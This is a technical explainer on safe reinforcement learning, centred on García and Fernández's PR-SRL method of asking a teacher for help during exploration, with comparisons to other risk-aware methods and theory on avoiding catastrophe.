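Stronger evidence would take many more runs. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. The trials must also come from the conditions in which the system will operate, so no number of simulated helicopter runs would set a bound on how often a real helicopter would crash.

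## Deciding whether the method fits a task

PR-SRL is only worth using where a failure during learning does real damage. Otherwise, García and Fernández consider other exploration methods good options, and those need no teacher. Even where failures are damaging, PR-SRL has several alternatives. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also by García and Fernández, reviews them and is a useful guide to choosing a method.

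### Changing the goal or changing the exploration

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that keep the usual goal of maximising expected return but change how the agent explores.

A 1994 example by Matthias Heger shows that changing an agent's goal can change which policy it chooses. Policy A has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and policy B has 310 + 2γ, so an agent that maximises expected return chooses A. But A's return can fall as low as 44 + 2γ, while B's never falls below 310 + 2γ, so an agent that maximises its worst-case return chooses B.

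The main approaches, with the drawbacks that García and Fernández found, are as follows:

| What changes | Approach | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Maximise the worst possible return | Too pessimistic |
| Goal | Weigh return against a measure of risk | No warning of danger early in learning |
| Goal | Maximise return within fixed limits | Often too hard to compute |
| Exploration | Start from examples or a rough policy | Later exploration can still end in catastrophe |
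| Exploration | Derive a policy from recorded demonstrations | The teacher's quality limits the result |
| Exploration | Ask a teacher for help during learning | Misses long-term danger |
| Exploration | Learn a risk measure and avoid high values | No protection until the agent has learned it |

Most methods that change the learning objective are meant to produce a safe final policy, but the agent may have to fail many times during training before its risk estimates are any good. Some of the risk measures are also poor guides to danger. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and entering an error state ends the episode. A policy that heads straight for an error state has no more variance in its return than one that heads straight for a goal, so penalizing variance would not steer the agent away from error states.

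PR-SRL is an "ask for help" method, in which the learner decides when it needs the teacher. The alternative is for the teacher to watch and step in, but this takes constant attention, and a human may react differently to two very similar situations.

Methods in the group differ mainly in when the learner asks. In 1997 Jeffery Clouse had the learner ask when its estimates for all the available actions were close together. This works badly in a maze, where most moves are about equally good. A year later, Getachew Hailu and Gerald Sommer had a robot ask when its state was far from any it had stored, which is essentially the rule PI-SRL uses.

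Michael Rosenstein and Andrew Barto instead took a weighted average of the teacher's action and the learner's. Averaging can be dangerous. If the teacher would pass an obstacle on the left and the learner would pass it on the right, the averaged action would lead straight into it. PR-SRL avoids this by choosing one action or the other at each step.

PR-SRL already existed when the survey came out, so the 2019 paper is the full account of the algorithm, not a later application of the survey's ideas.

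### Danger that builds up over many steps

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández write that teacher advice keeps the agent away from catastrophic states from the first steps of learning. They mainly criticize most of these methods, including PI-SRL, for judging risk from the current state alone, which detects immediate danger but may be too late to prevent an accident. PR-SRL reacts earlier, but it also looks only at the current state. If an action in a familiar state leads to an unavoidable crash ten steps later, the agent's distance to familiar states stays small until it starts to leave them, so PR-SRL can't detect the danger before then.

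García and Fernández propose to remedy this by adding a learned estimate of Geibel and Wysotzki's risk, ρ(s), the chance of reaching an error state from state s. The agent would ask for help if its state was unfamiliar or if ρ(s) exceeded a limit. The distance-based check for unfamiliar states would protect it early on, and the learned estimate would later help it anticipate errors. Another option is to include ρ in the objective, for example by maximising ξV(s) − ρ(s), where V is the expected return and ξ weights return relative to risk. They left both combinations for future research.

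The agent learns ρ from failures. In a 2012 experiment by García and Fernández, where a moving cart had to balance a pole, Geibel and Wysotzki's method needed about 6,000 episodes to learn ρ. If PR-SRL prevented every crash, it would never collect the data needed to learn ρ, and a user would have to get that data elsewhere, such as from simulated crashes or accident records.

### A teacher that copes with the learner's mistakes

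The teacher must act safely in states it would never reach by itself, because the learner's exploration will lead the system into them. García and Fernández expect the teacher's actions to be safer than random ones, but not necessarily correct. A user could check this before training by running the teacher and pushing the system slightly off course.

The teacher in PR-SRL must also cope with interruptions. The algorithm makes a new random choice at every step, so the teacher may act once, lose control for two steps and then get it back. A controller that carries out a plan over several steps might not cope with this. García and Fernández's teachers choose each action from the current state alone, so they have no plan to interrupt.

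The teacher must also be able to respond as fast as the task requires. In the helicopter task, it may have to answer ten times a second, which rules out a human. SIMBA needs only 52 decisions per episode, which an experienced manager could plausibly supply.

Many machines already have a cautious controller that could serve as the teacher. In 2019, García and Fernández left tests in real environments for future work, and a year later García and Shafie ran one on a walking robot.

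### Smooth dynamics and constant conditions

PR-SRL reuses an action in states near the one where it was stored. This works only if nearby states have similar best actions and similar actions in similar states have similar effects. A car heading for the middle of an obstacle violates the first assumption, because a small shift to one side changes the best action from steering left to steering right.

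García and Fernández argued that PI-SRL could handle such abrupt changes because it had learned to park a car around an obstacle. But at the noise level (σ) that gave the highest score, it averaged 78.8 collisions in 500 attempts, or about one in six. With σ a hundred times smaller, it had no collisions but barely improved on the teacher.

Conditions also need to stay roughly as they were when the agent learned its policy. In the parking test where PI-SRL's car kept hitting the wall with no exploratory noise, García and Fernández had raised the standard deviation of the disturbance from 0.1 to 0.3 (steering commands ranged from −1 to 1). At 0.1, the same policy had no collisions, even with a little exploration. At a still higher level of disturbance, the car collided on every attempt.

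Setting σ to 0 stops the agent's own experiments, but the environment can still push it into danger. In the car task, a disturbance slightly improved scores because it took the car onto new routes and the agent stored the teacher's actions from the successful ones. But a clean safety record applies only to the conditions under which it was recorded. If the wind picks up or the steering wears out, the user should test the teacher again and recalculate θ before letting the agent continue.

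### A distance that means something

The user also needs a distance measure under which nearby states are alike. García and Fernández used Euclidean distance and chose tasks in which it had already worked. They acknowledged in 2012 that it is unsuitable for many problems, and that an agent might do better by learning a measure for the task.

One weakness is that the formula treats all the numbers in a state alike, whatever their units. For example, the helicopter's orientation is represented by three components of a quaternion, a standard way of encoding rotations. Tilting a level helicopter by an angle α moves these three numbers a distance of sin(α/2). At the crash limit of 30 degrees, this distance is 0.26, less than the threshold θ of 0.3.

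If the program used the raw numbers, as the formula implies, a helicopter could therefore tilt to the crash limit and still count as in a known state, provided its other nine numbers matched those of a stored upright state. PI-SRL would then leave the learner in control, while PR-SRL with k = 6 would call on the teacher about 54% of the time. In practice, a tilting helicopter also gains speed, which increases the distance, but a user shouldn't rely on that. A simple precaution is to divide each number by its crash limit before computing distances, and to calculate θ from the rescaled numbers.

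### When familiar states border dangerous ones

García and Fernández stress that an unknown state is not necessarily dangerous. Calling the teacher in a harmless unknown state, such as an empty stretch of car park, slows learning but does no damage.

The method can also treat a dangerous state as safe, which is more serious than the reverse. It judges risk by the agent's distance from stored states, which reflects how much experience the agent has nearby rather than how close it is to an accident. If the best route runs alongside a wall, the agent stores more states along it with practice, and its distance from the nearest one approaches 0. With k = 6, the teacher then acts on less than 1% of steps, so the agent becomes less cautious even though the wall is just as close. If a stored state lies within θ of the wall, even a collision can count as a known state.

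The 2012 experiments suggest that how close the known states are to danger matters a great deal. In the pole-balancing task, high scores come from keeping the pole upright and the cart in the centre, so learning moves the known states away from danger. In training runs of 12,000 attempts with high noise, 126 failures occurred in the first 4,000 attempts and 117 in the remaining 8,000, so the failure rate roughly halved. The helicopter's known states were far from the crash limits from the start. In the car-parking task, shorter routes brought the known states closer to the obstacle.

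García and Fernández tested PR-SRL on the helicopter and SIMBA tasks, but not on car parking. Good performance and safety go together in the helicopter task, so it is unclear how well the gradual risk function works when the best policy takes the agent close to danger, and there are reasons to expect it to do worse.

García and Fernández suggested, as future work, a mechanism to detect known states that can lead directly to an error state. A user who already knows which states are dangerous can add such a mechanism by hand. Alborz Geramifard and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, had the agent check each proposed action against a list of forbidden states and use the teacher's action if the check failed. This check requires a correct list and at least a rough model of what each action will do.

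### Learning from earlier tasks what to avoid

In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) developed a method for users who have no safe teacher but have experience of other tasks in the same environment. They criticised PI-SRL for needing a safe policy and for relying on Euclidean distance. Their agent uses earlier tasks to learn which actions to avoid in new ones. The tasks must have the same states, actions and dynamics, and differ only in their rewards.

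The method works as follows:

1. For each earlier task, the agent calculates how much worse an action is than the best one available in that state.
2. It looks for actions that are bad in all the tasks, using a score that combines how bad they are on average with how well the tasks agree.
3. From these it learns a "prior", a separate set of Q-values in which such actions score badly.
4. In a new task, whenever it is about to explore with an action whose prior value is below the average for that state, it picks another with probability ρ. (This ρ is a setting, usually 0.95, and has nothing to do with the risk of reaching an error state.)

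Karimpanal and colleagues tried this on the office map from Fernández and Veloso's work, with four earlier goals. Most of the actions the agent learned to avoid led into walls. It had fewer collisions and learned faster than ordinary Q-learning. PI-SRL started slightly better but hardly improved.

That comparison is weak evidence of how PR-SRL performs on its usual tasks. A robot that can only move in four directions can't make the small changes to its actions that PI-SRL depends on. Karimpanal and colleagues also list k = 6 among PI-SRL's settings, but PI-SRL has no such parameter, so it isn't clear which risk function they used.

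They also derived how much the prior reduces unsafe exploration. If U of the |A| available actions are unsafe, and the prior recognises an unsafe action with probability C, the chance of an unsafe exploratory action falls to this fraction of its usual value:

1 − ρ(|A|C − U) / (|A| − U)

With four actions, one of them unsafe, and ρ = 0.95, a perfect prior reduces the chance of an unsafe choice to 5% of its usual value. A prior that misses one unsafe action in ten (C = 0.9) reduces it only to 18%, which means more than three times as many unsafe choices as with a perfect prior.

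The agent still has to learn the earlier tasks, and it may crash while learning them. In an earlier survey, García and Fernández raised this objection to transfer between risky tasks. The prior also depends on the layout of the environment. It gave the agent a head start on three altered versions of the map, but not on one where most of the obstacles had moved two cells up and to the right.

In a task with continuous actions and 12 hazards, a constrained reinforcement learning method was much safer than PR-SRL but earned less reward. The constrained method had direct access to a signal for safety violations. Such a method is also worth considering for a user who can define violations precisely and tolerate some during training.

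### What theory can guarantee

García and Fernández test PR-SRL in experiments but don't prove that it is safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent that asks for help can have a safety guarantee. At each step, the agent observes a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, the paper's term for a teacher. μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe on that step. The product of these probabilities over all steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

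Their key assumption, local generalization, resembles the smoothness that PR-SRL requires:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. If the agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in a similar situation x′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between x and x′.

In the helicopter task, a fixed distance threshold gives little guarantee against a crash. An agent that copies the teacher's actions within a distance θ adds a risk of up to Lθ per step, or up to 6,000Lθ over 6,000 steps. To keep the total below 1% with θ = 0.3, L would have to be below about 0.000006. The actual risk may be far smaller than this worst case.

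Plaut and colleagues also proved that, in general, an agent must either ask the mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both approach 0 as the number of steps grows.

This guarantee doesn't apply to PR-SRL because it covers an agent that tries to be as safe as its mentor, whereas PR-SRL adds noise to its actions to get more reward than its teacher. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the theory to agents that also seek reward, in environments where some mistakes are permanent. However, its method relies on distances between states, so its regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is a serious limitation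 for a task like the helicopter's, where each state has 12 numbers.

Other theoretical work doesn't use distances. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes an idealised agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor. The mentor can be far from optimal, but the user must be able to trust it not to cause a disaster. A related agent by Vanessa Kosoy takes an action in a given state only if it has already seen the mentor take it there. Such an agent can choose the best of its mentor's actions, but it can't discover actions the mentor has never tried, as PR-SRL does to improve on its teacher.
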